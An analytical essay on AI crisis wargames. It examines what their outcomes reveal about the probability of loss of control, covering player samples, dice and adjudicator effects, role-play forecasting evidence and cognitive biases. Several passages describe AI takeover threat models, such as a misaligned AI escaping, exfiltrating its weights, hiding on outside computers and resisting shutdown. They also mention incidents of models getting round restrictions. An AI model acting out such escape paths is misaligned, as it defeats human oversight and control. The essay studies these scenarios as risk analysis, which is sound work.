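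The players were not a random sample of the people who would handle a real crisis. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who work on AI risk. Existing groups, including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, arranged the other 38. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and none in China, while eight were fully remote. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

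Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the play more realistic, and that seems right for the technical side. It helps less with the Chinese roles, because the players came mostly from the United States and Europe and were more comfortable in Western roles. Even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

In these games, the Chinese government was at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. That is evidence of how Western players interested in AI risk imagine China's leaders. If officials who knew those leaders well had played China as more reckless, more teams might have reached the final level without doing the safety research, and more safety rolls would have failed.

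The group of players also changed over the four years. As AI became a bigger public issue, players arrived knowing more about its risks, and the facilitators noticed that games focused more on races and the difficulty of cooperation. A frequency calculated across all the games would therefore mix results from different kinds of player.

### Starting in April 2027

The AI Futures Project's exercise begins later than Intelligence Rising does, in April 2027, when the superhuman programmer described earlier already exists and the model weights have already been stolen. The AI Futures Project explains that this is the last point in its scenario that feels anything like a robust prediction. It expects no major government intervention before then, but thinks governments will consider extreme moves afterwards.

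The designers also fix how fast the AI improves. Adler, who played the AI in one run, reports that its abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, which predicts superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, so the players had perhaps three rounds to change course before the AI became superhuman. The AI Futures Project reports that most runs finish with the development of superintelligence. This starting point and pace make that outcome likely unless the players agree very quickly to stop.

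Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher thinks its time to war game AI superintelligence scenarios* (2025) describes Adler's run as a five-hour exercise with 12 participants. The roles included the US president, the president's chief of staff and one person representing everybody working on AI safety. Adler and the *AI 2027* team believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful systems might or might not share human values. The game reflects this belief by using dice to set the AI's values.

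Dice have an advantage over a facilitator's choice here, because nobody can make the AI a villain for the sake of a better story. But somebody has to decide which results of the roll mean a misaligned AI, and that decision goes straight into the count of bad endings. Suppose that the dice produce a misaligned AI in two-thirds of runs, that 85% of those runs end badly, and that 10% of runs with an aligned AI end badly too. The share of bad endings is then

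(2/3 × 85%) + (1/3 × 10%) = 60%.

If the designers changed the dice so that only a third of runs had a misaligned AI, the share would fall to 35%, even if every player went on making the same decisions as before. (These numbers are invented, like all the others in these calculations.)

Even a reliable 60% would apply only to worlds that reach a state like the game's opening. If the chance of reaching one is 20%, those worlds contribute 0.2 × 60%, or 12%, to the probability of a bad outcome. The game doesn't cover the other 80%, in which, for example, nobody steals the weights, governments step in early or progress takes twenty years. The total probability could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if all those other worlds turned out well, to 92%, if they all turned out badly.

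An opening scenario combines several conditions, so a start that the designers regard as close to a prediction can still have only a 20% chance. If a superhuman programmer by 2027, a close Chinese rival and a successful theft each had a 60% chance and were independent, all three would occur together only about 22% of the time. In practice they are probably linked, since a closer race gives China more reason to steal, and this could raise the figure.

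Some features of the exercise could instead make bad endings too rare. Adler thinks a real superintelligence could probably devise better plans than the person playing it, so a real system with the same values might defeat governments that held out against Adler. Because such errors can make an in-game frequency either too high or too low, nobody can correct it simply by lowering it.

### The adjudicator's beliefs and the clock

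No set of rules covers everything players think of, so the adjudicator has to fill the gaps. Avin and colleagues write that results in the early, unstructured version of Intelligence Rising depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or picture of how the world works. The facilitators tried to keep this picture accurate by following AI research. After each game, they also asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitators had decided the results of actions.

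An adjudicator's habits can matter as much as the beliefs themselves. Imagine a path to loss of control with five steps, and an adjudicator who thinks that each step has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole path succeeds is then

0.7^5 ≈ 17%.

If the adjudicator rolls dice with those odds at every step, the AI will escape in about 17% of the runs in which it tries this path. But a busy adjudicator may just announce whichever result seems more likely. Every step then succeeds, and the AI escapes in 100% of those runs. The adjudicator holds the same beliefs in both cases, and the players may make the same moves.

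Some endings are hard to classify as good or bad. In the three-president game that ended in 2035, the sources for the press reports of AGI gave confidence levels from 25% to 75% that the system was safe. Different analysts might count this ending as a success, count it as a disaster, or leave it out.

Adjudicators also have little time. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's post on the forum LessWrong, had played both the AI Futures exercise and a shorter game called The Endgame. The commenter wanted to trust that each game responded accurately to players' creative strategies, but felt that both were limited by how much time the person in charge had to improvise rulings. An unusual plan to contain an AI takes longer to judge than a familiar one, so the adjudicator may be more likely to reject or simplify it. If so, hurried games would undercount good outcomes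 that depend on clever plans, and the AI's clever plans would also be rejected or simplified more often.

The Endgame shows how much can depend on such rulings. About 40 people played it over three rounds. They had no budgets or other resource limits, so a company could announce a new model and a government could announce a cyberattack, subject only to the discretion of the person running the game. The United States and China went to war early on. Including only two states may presuppose a conflict between them, according to the post about the game.

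In the author's plan for a successor game, the AI would gain abilities in stages until it became "virtually unstoppable". The author argues that an even contest would be boring and a poor analogue of the real danger, which is that such an AI could grow unnoticed until it was too late. The argument about realism may be sound, but how often the AI won such a game would largely depend on how quickly the rules let it move up through the stages.

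Players are also short of time. Avin and colleagues noticed that when the technology tree offered too many options, some players chose at random or took the first that seemed good enough. They attributed this partly to the rules but thought it might reflect a real problem, since decision-makers could be overwhelmed in the same way if AI sped up its own development. A short session can also make actions too easy. A player with half an hour to cover several months of events has very little time to think, but can close every data centre in a country with one sentence, while a real president would need lawyers, inspectors and probably police.

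### Asking players for unlikely moves

Avin and colleagues wanted actions in the early games to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that one action in ten should be one the player thought had only a 10% chance of being taken in reality.

A realistic game would usually include some unlikely events. If every decision were between a 90% option and a 10% option, players would match those odds by choosing the unlikely one a tenth of the time. Players who always chose the likelier option would make their world too predictable. Over 40 such decisions, the chance that nobody ever chooses the unlikely option is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so a game without surprises would be very unusual.

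The distortion comes from the player's freedom to choose which unlikely action to take, and when. A president might have a dozen improbable options, most of them dull, such as reorganising a ministry. A player who wants an exciting game is more likely to choose the secret laboratory or the missile strike, so the instruction could produce the right number of surprises but too many dramatic ones. A reckless move in the last turn also leaves the other players no time to repair the damage. The probabilities themselves may be wrong too, since they are one player's guesses about an office that the player has probably never held.

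### Changing one rule at a time

A conditional claim avoids many of these problems because it states the rules with the result. "With these players, a start in April 2027 and this pace of progress, most runs reached superintelligence" can be true whether or not the start and the pace are realistic. Such claims become more useful when designers change one assumption and see whether the result changes. One person who played two AI Futures runs reported that the humans won easily when a worried and competent US government led, and that the AIs won easily when China led instead.

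Two runs are too few to separate the effect of the changed role from chance, but the same approach would work with more runs. The designers could use it to test the finding that no team in Intelligence Rising would delay its AI. They could tell half of the groups that the game ends after the next turn and the other half that it will continue for several more. If the teams expecting a longer game began to wait, the earlier refusals would look like a result of the game's approaching end. If they still refused, the finding would be more robust, at least for players of this kind.

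In 2023, the designers of Intelligence Rising changed its rules by adding a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their sample of 43, which kept the rules in the sample consistent. Comparing the two sets of games could show whether players who start with better policy ideas reach better endings. The two groups would need similar knowledge of AI risk, though, because players were becoming better informed over the same period.

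Designers can test some rules without playing the game. If one unsafe AI is enough to cause a bad ending and each AI's safety is rolled independently, three teams produce more bad endings than one at any chance of safety except exactly 0 or 1. But if safe AIs can contain an unsafe one, so that a bad ending with three teams requires two unsafe AIs, three teams produce fewer bad endings than one as long as each AI is more likely to be safe than not, but not certain to be. At a 0.8 chance of safety, for example, bad endings fall from 20% with one team to 10.4% with three. The effect of adding teams therefore depends on whether safe AIs could restrain an unsafe one, which researchers would have to investigate with real AI systems.

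## What repeated games and outside evidence can say about likelihood

Rules and adjudicators settle much of what happens in an AI crisis game, but the players still make real choices. A team deciding whether to launch an imaginary dangerous model argues under time pressure and then commits to a decision. The best case for treating games as evidence of likelihood rests on these choices. The course of an AI crisis would depend heavily on how a few governments and companies reacted to one another. There is no past crisis of this kind to study, and people who try to predict such reactions on their own often get them wrong. In a game, players actually react to one another. If many different groups make the same decision, real officials and executives might too.

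Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, supports part of this case in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). Players in a game about military command really do pass on information and give orders, so he argues that analysts can treat that part of the game as experimental data, but not the simulated battle. By the same reasoning, analysts of an AI crisis game can treat the players' decisions as experimental data, but not what the adjudicator says the AI does next.

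### What a count of zero rules out

Intelligence Rising provides the clearest example of a repeated decision. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team in their 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. Suppose for now that the games were independent, and let p be the chance that a game of this kind includes such a delay. The chance of seeing no delay in 43 games is then (1 − p)^43. It drops below 5% once p is greater than

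1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 6.7%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out a delay rate above about one game in 15. The same formula gives much weaker bounds for fewer games.

| Runs without the event | A set of this size | Highest rate the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | RAND's Robot Insurgency | 53% |
| 10 | RAND's Viral Uplift | 26% |
| 17 | Intelligence Rising games with a completed record form | 16% |
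| 43 | All Intelligence Rising games in the study | 6.7% |

If none of the four Robot Insurgency groups had recommended a particular response, half of all such groups might still recommend it. The bound for Intelligence Rising should be slightly higher than 6.7%, because the facilitators offered teams the choice in almost all the games, not all of them.

A more serious problem is that the 43 games were not independent, because the same three people facilitated them all. If one facilitator tends to describe a delay as a surrender to the other side, that habit will affect all of that person's games. Statisticians handle this by working out how many independent observations would carry the same information. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that each game had one facilitator and that the three divided the games equally, with about 14 each. (The real split was less even, and they ran some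 games together.) If the correlation between games with the same facilitator is r, the 43 games are worth roughly

43 / (1 + 13.3r)

independent ones. If r is 0.25, that comes to about 10 games, and the bound rises from 6.7% to 26%. If r is 1, so that each facilitator's games always turn out alike, only three observations remain and the bound is 63%. Nobody can estimate r from this result, because every game ended the same way and there is no variation to compare.

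Shared rules cause a different problem, which correcting the sample size cannot fix. Another thousand games under the same rules would bring the bound close to zero, but the bound would still describe only teams choosing near the end of a game with victory conditions. Rubel's experience suggests that the bias is toward aggression. He writes that players are usually more aggressive than they would be in reality, partly because no lives are at stake and partly because the game has no "tomorrow" to save anything for. In Cold War games at the college, players on the American side often lost their amphibious ships by leaving them exposed.

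The finding is also limited to the last step, when no player with a finished system ready to deploy chose to stop. Some players did slow down earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a decision to pause development before reaching AGI frequently led to better outcomes in their games, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

### How much a run should change a belief

A bound on p is a limit on how often something happens in a game. To learn about the world from it, an analyst has to estimate how much more often a path would appear in the game if it were likely in reality than if it were not.

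Suppose that a reader gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that a certain path to loss of control is likely in the real world. Suppose also that the path would appear in 90% of runs if the hypothesis were true, because good players and adjudicators would find their way to it. If the hypothesis were false, the path would still appear in 60% of runs, because it makes a good story and the players came to explore disasters. After the reader sees one run in which the path appears, Bayes' rule gives

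(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

The run is evidence, but it moves the belief by only four percentage points. If the designers had scripted the path, it would appear in every run whether or not the hypothesis were true, so the belief would stay at 10%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5. A game in which the path is hard to reach can be far more informative. If the path appeared in 30% of runs when it was likely in the world and in only 3% when it was not, a single appearance would raise the same 10% belief to about 53%.

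Repetition helps only if the reader also counts the runs in which the path does not appear. With the original rates, ten appearances in ten independent runs would raise the belief from 10% to about 86%, but eight in ten would raise it only to 15%. The path turns up in most runs whether or not the belief is true, so each appearance adds only a little support. Each run without it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4, or a quarter, and two such runs cancel nearly all the support from the other eight. A reader who hears only about the eight would end up far too confident.

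All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any AI crisis game. To measure them, researchers would have to run a game on many real crises, some that followed the path and some that did not, and compare the results. They cannot do this for loss of control, but they have done something similar for ordinary conflicts between people.

### Role-play tested against real decisions

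Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, studied whether groups acting out a conflict reach the same decision as the real parties. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three methods on six real conflicts. Some students read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same. Other students acted the conflict out, and each group's decision counted as one forecast.

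In one of the conflicts, nurses had gone on strike over pay. Two students played managers, two played union negotiators, and a fifth played a mediator. The parties had to accept the mediator if they failed to agree within 30 minutes. The students wore name badges and could hold private talks. Green used no actors or special equipment. Of the 22 groups, 18 reached the same settlement as the real parties.

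Across the six conflicts, 64% of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for the students who used only their judgement. Random picks would have been correct 27% of the time. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one of the original six. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight.

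| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steel company considers building new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
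| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every row. Repeating it also helped, as the most common decision among the role-playing groups matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in only three. This is the best published support for running a game many times and looking at the most frequent result. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how well each method would do, they expected the game theorists to do better, with median guesses of 50% for the game theorists and 40% for role-play.

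People seem to forecast conflicts more accurately when they act out the roles together than when they only think about them. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) report 60% accuracy across nine conflicts for novices who interacted in their roles. Avin and colleagues note in their summary of this research that both experts and non-experts forecast badly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position.

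In 2002, Erev, Roth and colleagues and, separately, Goodwin published criticisms of the studies, suggesting that game theorists might predict some kinds of conflict better than others. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that these concerns did not threaten the studies' conclusion, and chose the three later conflicts to match types that game theorists had tried to predict. On those three, the game theorists' accuracy rose to 39%, but role-play reached 63%.

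The choice of conflicts still affects the results. Green dropped one conflict, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, because only one party to the conflict was present. The game theorists had beaten the role-players on it by 84% to 76%, and leaving it out lowers the game theorists' average on the original conflicts from 37% to 28%.

The comparison may also be unfair to game theory. Green found no sign that the experts had built formal models, so the results measure how well game theorists forecast when they are emailed a problem. Of the 558 people Green first approached, only 21 sent forecasts, and they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Green also acknowledges that eight conflicts are a small sample and that he and his colleagues compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the real conflicts had ended. They therefore already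 knew which option each of those lists had to include.

Nearly all the evidence comes from two collaborators, Green and Armstrong. In 2005, Green could find no other comparisons of this kind. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, praised the study's competence and the unusually large improvement, but he was not an independent judge, because he had supplied many of the earlier role-play results. The 64% and 62% averages also share five conflicts and most of the same role-plays, so the second figure only partly confirms the first. Even so, role-play was twice as accurate as unaided judgement, and a gap that large and consistent is hard to attribute to chance. A replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be more informative than another set of conflicts from the same team.

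### From pay disputes to advanced AI

Avin and colleagues cite this research in support of Intelligence Rising. Following Armstrong, they say role-play suits situations in which people expect large changes and the decision-makers are in conflict. An AI crisis meets both conditions.

Green's 2002 study also describes a role-play of a market that did not yet exist. In 1999, New Zealand's government split its remaining electricity generator into three companies. Executives at a private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new market would behave, so they played the managers of the rival companies. The behaviour in the role-play differed so much from what they believed that they ignored it. One of their managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had come at some cost to the company. Because the market was new, the players could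 not have copied the answer from experience. But this is one anecdote, and managers whose role-play had turned out wrong would have had less reason to tell Green about it.

The results also weaken the objection that players in AI crisis games are not the people they portray. Green's role-players were mostly students with no special knowledge of the conflicts. When groups of them played officials of two Middle Eastern dictatorships close to war, they reached the real outcome nine times in ten. Western players may be better at playing Chinese leaders than their discomfort suggests, although the game theorists also found this conflict the easiest to predict.

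Other differences count against extending Green's results to AI crisis games. His groups started from situations that had occurred, while an AI crisis game starts from one that may never occur, so his findings support at most a claim about how people would respond if the opening scenario came true. His participants also chose from lists of three to six decisions built to include the correct one, and nobody can draw up such a list for a crisis involving a superintelligence.

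The role-players also settled the outcome themselves, by agreeing or failing to agree, so no adjudicator had to decide whether a cyberattack worked or a model stayed hidden. They all played human characters. A student probably understands roughly what an angry nurse wants, but nobody knows whether a person can imagine what a superintelligence would want, and no experiment has tested this.

AI crisis games also string many decisions together. If role-play predicts a single decision correctly 62% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get a sequence of five decisions entirely right in only

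0.62^5 ≈ 9%

of cases. Later decisions also depend on earlier ones, so one early mistake can send the rest of the game into a situation that the real parties would never face.

Researchers could test the method on AI policy decisions that are still open. Before a legislature votes on an AI bill, or before two companies decide whether to share safety research, 20 groups could act out the negotiation and record what they decide. After a few dozen such cases, the researchers would know how often the groups' most common result matched the real decision. These cases would still not show how well the method predicts an AI's behaviour, but they would measure its accuracy on AI policy decisions directly, instead of relying on an analogy with Dutch artists and striking nurses.

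### Whether war games predict

Many wargamers would object to using games to judge likelihood, because they commonly hold that games give insights and do not predict. Rubel thinks this view is true but incomplete. He defines valid knowledge as knowledge that matches the world closely enough to help solve problems. Someone who knows how choices lead to consequences can make better decisions than someone who guesses, and to that extent valid knowledge does predict. But a war is also shaped by thousands of small accidents that no decision-maker controls. Rubel concludes that a game "can never be truly predictive" and calls the knowledge it produces "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to some potential links between cause and effect.

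Accidents prevent anyone from predicting the result of a single war with confidence, but they don't prevent a forecaster from giving a result a 30% chance. A better reason to doubt such estimates comes from John Hanley's work, which Rubel uses to sort problems by what people do not know about them. When a submarine could be anywhere in a certain area, naval staff can calculate its chance of being in each part. In other problems, important elements are so poorly understood that nobody can set up the calculation. Rubel calls this structural indeterminacy and puts war mostly in this category. A contest with an AI of unknown aims and abilities surely belongs there too. Repeatedly playing a game about such a problem still produces frequencies, but they reflect the designers' guesses about the missing structure.

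Rubel also distinguishes games by how they settle results. In a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules determine who finds whom and who wins each fight. If the rules represent reality well, he thinks analysts can study the outcome as a kind of artificial military history. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide, and they sometimes work backwards from a situation that the organisers need the players to reach. He writes that such games can reveal relationships and flaws in plans but cannot show "who would win". The AI Futures Project's exercise and RAND's games are largely freely assessed. Intelligence Rising uses fixed rules for research and a facilitator's judgement for most policy actions.

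Rubel's warning about counting applies to claims such as "the AI escaped in most games". A large military organisation once gave more weight to a finding the more often it emerged from different war games. Rubel objects that these findings were the opinions of senior experts, and that the same experts repeated them from game to game, which gave their views "artificial weight". Games also differ in purpose. In his example, several ships of one type are sunk in two games, but in the second game the umpires sank them on purpose to see how commanders handled the reports, so those losses aren't evidence of a weakness in the ship. An analyst who added up AI escapes across RAND's exercises and Intelligence Rising would make the same mistake.

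Rubel therefore recommends using several games to build a picture of a problem, without attaching significance to how often something happens. This advice is too strict to apply to every case. Rubel himself accepts statistics from simple games that researchers run many times as experiments on command, and he says that a hundred or a thousand repetitions would show how unusual a freak run of dice was. Language models can supply that many repetitions, though runs by one model share its tendencies. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising fall in between. They used the same core rules, and the decision not to delay was a real group decision, so it makes sense to count how often it occurred. Counting failed safety rolls would only reflect the odds of the dice.

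*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the well-known recent game that comes closest to Rubel's rigid type. The game, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, was played 24 times at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Rules drawn from historical data and military research settled most of the fighting, and the team changed its assumptions between runs. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios, with very heavy losses on all sides. China won when Taiwan fought without American help.

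The wording is careful. "Most scenarios" describes the games and would be hard to convert into a real-world percentage, because the team chose how many times to play each set of assumptions. If it had played more games without American help, China would have won more often. The invasion is a scripted premise, and Cancian and his co-authors state that modelling one does not make it inevitable or even probable. The results are conditional claims about who would win such a war and what would change the outcome. AI crisis games could report their results in the same way, but their designers have nothing comparable to the decades of data on how missiles and ships perform.

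### Estimating a path step by step

To estimate the probability of a path to loss of control, an analyst can use the game to describe the path and then look elsewhere for evidence about each step. The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. The path below resembles the one in the Washington game, and the probability ranges are invented.

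| Step | Evidence from outside the game | Invented range |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a model that could escape and hide | Forecasts and trends in test results | 50–90% |
| The model has aims that lead it to try | Alignment research and reported incidents | 5–50% |
| Its weights leave the company unnoticed | Security tests, model evaluations and incidents | 10–60% |
| It keeps running on outside computers | Evaluations of self-copying and estimates of the hardware needed | 20–80% |
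| People fail to regain control | Shutdown drills and experience with stubborn malware | 10–80% |

Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.005%, and multiplying the highest gives about 17%. The true values are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges, so these extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, but the range is still very wide. The calculation does show where better evidence would help. If security tests raised the lowest plausible value for an unnoticed escape from 10% to 40%, the lowest estimate for the whole path would rise fourfold.

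Forecasts suit the first step because people can check them later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 forecasting tournament that included both AI experts and professional forecasters. On the questions about AI benchmarks and computing power that came due in 2024 or 2025, all the forecasts were too low. Anyone who uses similar forecasts for the first step should probably expect capable models sooner than the median answer implies. The tournament offers no such guidance on the later steps, because few questions about them have come due.

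In a model evaluation, researchers give a model a task, such as copying itself to another machine. The measured success rate can replace an adjudicator's ruling. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since better instructions or tools might have brought out the ability. Test machines may also be easier or harder to break out of than a real data centre. An evaluation of self-copying measures only whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try.

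Incidents can help with that second question. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their models got round restrictions or acted on systems they were not supposed to touch, so some early steps have already happened outside any game. Calculating a rate also requires the number of agent sessions, which the companies know better than anyone else. Twenty incidents in ten million sessions would be two per million, while twenty in ten thousand would be one in 500. Undetected cases would make the true rate higher than the calculated one. An analyst also has to decide which incidents count towards which step, because a model that evades a restriction to finish its task has not shown that it would try to escape human control for good.

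This method can mislead because the steps are linked. A model capable enough to leave a data centre unnoticed is probably also better than average at staying hidden, so the fourth probability should be higher than it would be for a typical model. Splitting a path into more steps also tends to make it look less probable. Five steps at 80% each give 33%. If the analyst divides every step in two and again assigns 80% to each, the result falls to 11%, though the path has not changed. Each half-step would need about 89% to keep the original estimate. Finally, the product covers only one path, so even an accurate answer is a lower limit on the probability of losing control by any route.

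Games become useful again for the steps in the calculation that depend on human decisions, such as how quickly a government would order a shutdown after a clear warning. That question resembles the ones in Green's experiments. The organisers could fix the possible answers in advance, give 40 separate groups the same situation and let each group negotiate until it decides. If 30 of the groups took longer than a day to give the order, the estimate for a slow response would be 75%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way for sampling error alone. Any difference between the players and real officials would add further uncertainty.

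## Why a scenario seems more probable after it has been played or imagined

The person who supplies the probabilities for a step-by-step estimate may have just spent an afternoon playing an official who failed to stop an AI. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that imagining an event can make it seem more probable, even when people learn nothing new about it. If playing through an event has the same effect, players may leave a game with higher estimates than the evidence from the game justifies.

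### Adding a cause

A story is never more probable than any single event in it. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every world in which A and B both happen is also a world in which B happens. It can't be more probable that an AI will hide copies of itself and then take power than that an AI will take power by any means at all. People often judge the longer story more probable anyway. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published a long series of experiments on this error in 1983, called it the conjunction fallacy.

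In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

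| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

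Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Similarly, players of an AI crisis game experience one complete story, and usually nobody asks them how probable its ending is on its own.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how readily a cause would produce an effect than how probable the two are together. A break in relations seems quite likely if Soviet troops have just entered Poland, so people raise their estimate for the whole story, even though the invasion itself is improbable. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation. They ranked the statement that a man had killed an employee higher when it included the motive of stopping the employee from talking to the police. In similar problems, a motive had this effect when it was plausible but would not have come to mind unprompted.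 Schelling valued games because they supply ideas of this kind.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people judge "A and B" more probable than B alone because they read it as "B, given A", which can be more probable than B. They asked 147 students about a health survey, and 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Those students put the combination at 45% on average. A new group, asked what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%, so the first students had not simply answered that question.

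Perhaps people also use the word "probable" loosely. Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word by letting students bet on sequences of dice rolls. About two-thirds of those who could win real money bet on a sequence that could appear only if a shorter sequence, which they could have chosen instead, appeared too.

How often people make the error depends a lot on how the question is worded. When the health survey question described 100 men and asked for numbers of men instead of percentages, only 25% of students made the error. When students also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55, the rate fell to 11%. Someone collecting estimates after a game could likewise ask players to imagine 100 crises that start the same way and say in how many each step happens.

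Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main tool for judging probabilities. One reason is that people overrate the probability of an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps, compared with an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. An AI's escape plan is a chain of likely steps. It could fail in many unlikely ways, such as through a broken disk, a suspicious technician or a rival AI, none of which makes much of a story. A game built around the plan may therefore make its failure seem less likely than it is.

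### Imagining an outcome

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, some of 97 undergraduates imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who had imagined a Ford victory did. The exercise gave neither group any information about the race, so better knowledge could not explain the difference.

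Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and they thought this was because people build causal connections that lead to it. Carroll's simpler explanation was that imagining an event once makes it easier to imagine again, and that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind (the availability heuristic).

If events seem more likely when they are easy to imagine, trying to imagine a difficult one should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this on students in a 1985 experiment, later reprinted as the book chapter *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012). Some students read that a disease had symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read that it had symptoms that are hard to picture, such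 as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

Play could therefore make some paths to loss of control seem too improbable. Players can picture robots attacking a city more easily than they can picture an AI subtly altering its successor's training over several months. In Intelligence Rising, players often resisted scenarios in which one company became rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the players may have been judging markets realistically, or may have struggled to imagine something so unlike the present. They cite the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent. The disease experiment makes the second explanation plausible,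 but only an analysis of markets could rule out the first.

In a 1991 review of research on imagining and explaining, the psychologist Derek Koehler concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true can raise their confidence in it. While they assume it is true, they see the problem differently, interpret evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that supports it. These habits persist when they later judge how probable it is. Thinking seriously about an alternative can weaken the effect. Players in an AI crisis game are asked to treat a scenario as true for hours, though opponents with other plans may also make them think about alternatives.

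Several teams found similar effects in the early 1980s with other events and tasks. But the election and disease studies are old, their participants were students, and neither has a well-known large replication. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Both studies also measured beliefs soon after a short exercise, so they provide little evidence about what a player will believe a year after a game.

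### From imagining to playing

None of these experiments involved a game. The best-known argument that play persuades more strongly than reading comes from *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), by Perla and McGrady, two wargame designers at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation. They call a game a "story-living experience". They argue that readers of a novel briefly believe what they read and then sort fact from fiction, and that how hard they work at this depends on whether they might have to act on what they have read. Readers usually don't have to, but a player has to act at once, on the assumption that the story is true.

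Perla and McGrady conclude that players suspend disbelief twice, once when they take on a role and again when they use it to build the rest of the story. The designers write the opening, but the players' decisions produce much of what follows. Because players have to explain those decisions to the others in the room and deal with the results, they come to feel that the story is theirs. This may make it harder for them to dismiss the ending as the designers' invention.

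The laboratory evidence for the argument is slight. In one experiment, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became the first US president or a suspenseful one that made his election seem uncertain. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he was the first president, although they all knew it. Perla and McGrady acknowledge that this "doesn't prove much". A slower answer is also weak evidence of a changed belief, and the students read an account rather than playing a game.

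Their historical cases are more striking but hard to interpret. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, and it reportedly affected him more than everything he had learned about the subject from official sources. The White House also ran a wargame about bioterrorism in March 1998. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting in April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The novel and the game came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. Clinton may also have come to see an attack as more terrible without thinking it more probable. He did sensibly ask intelligence experts whether the book was credible.

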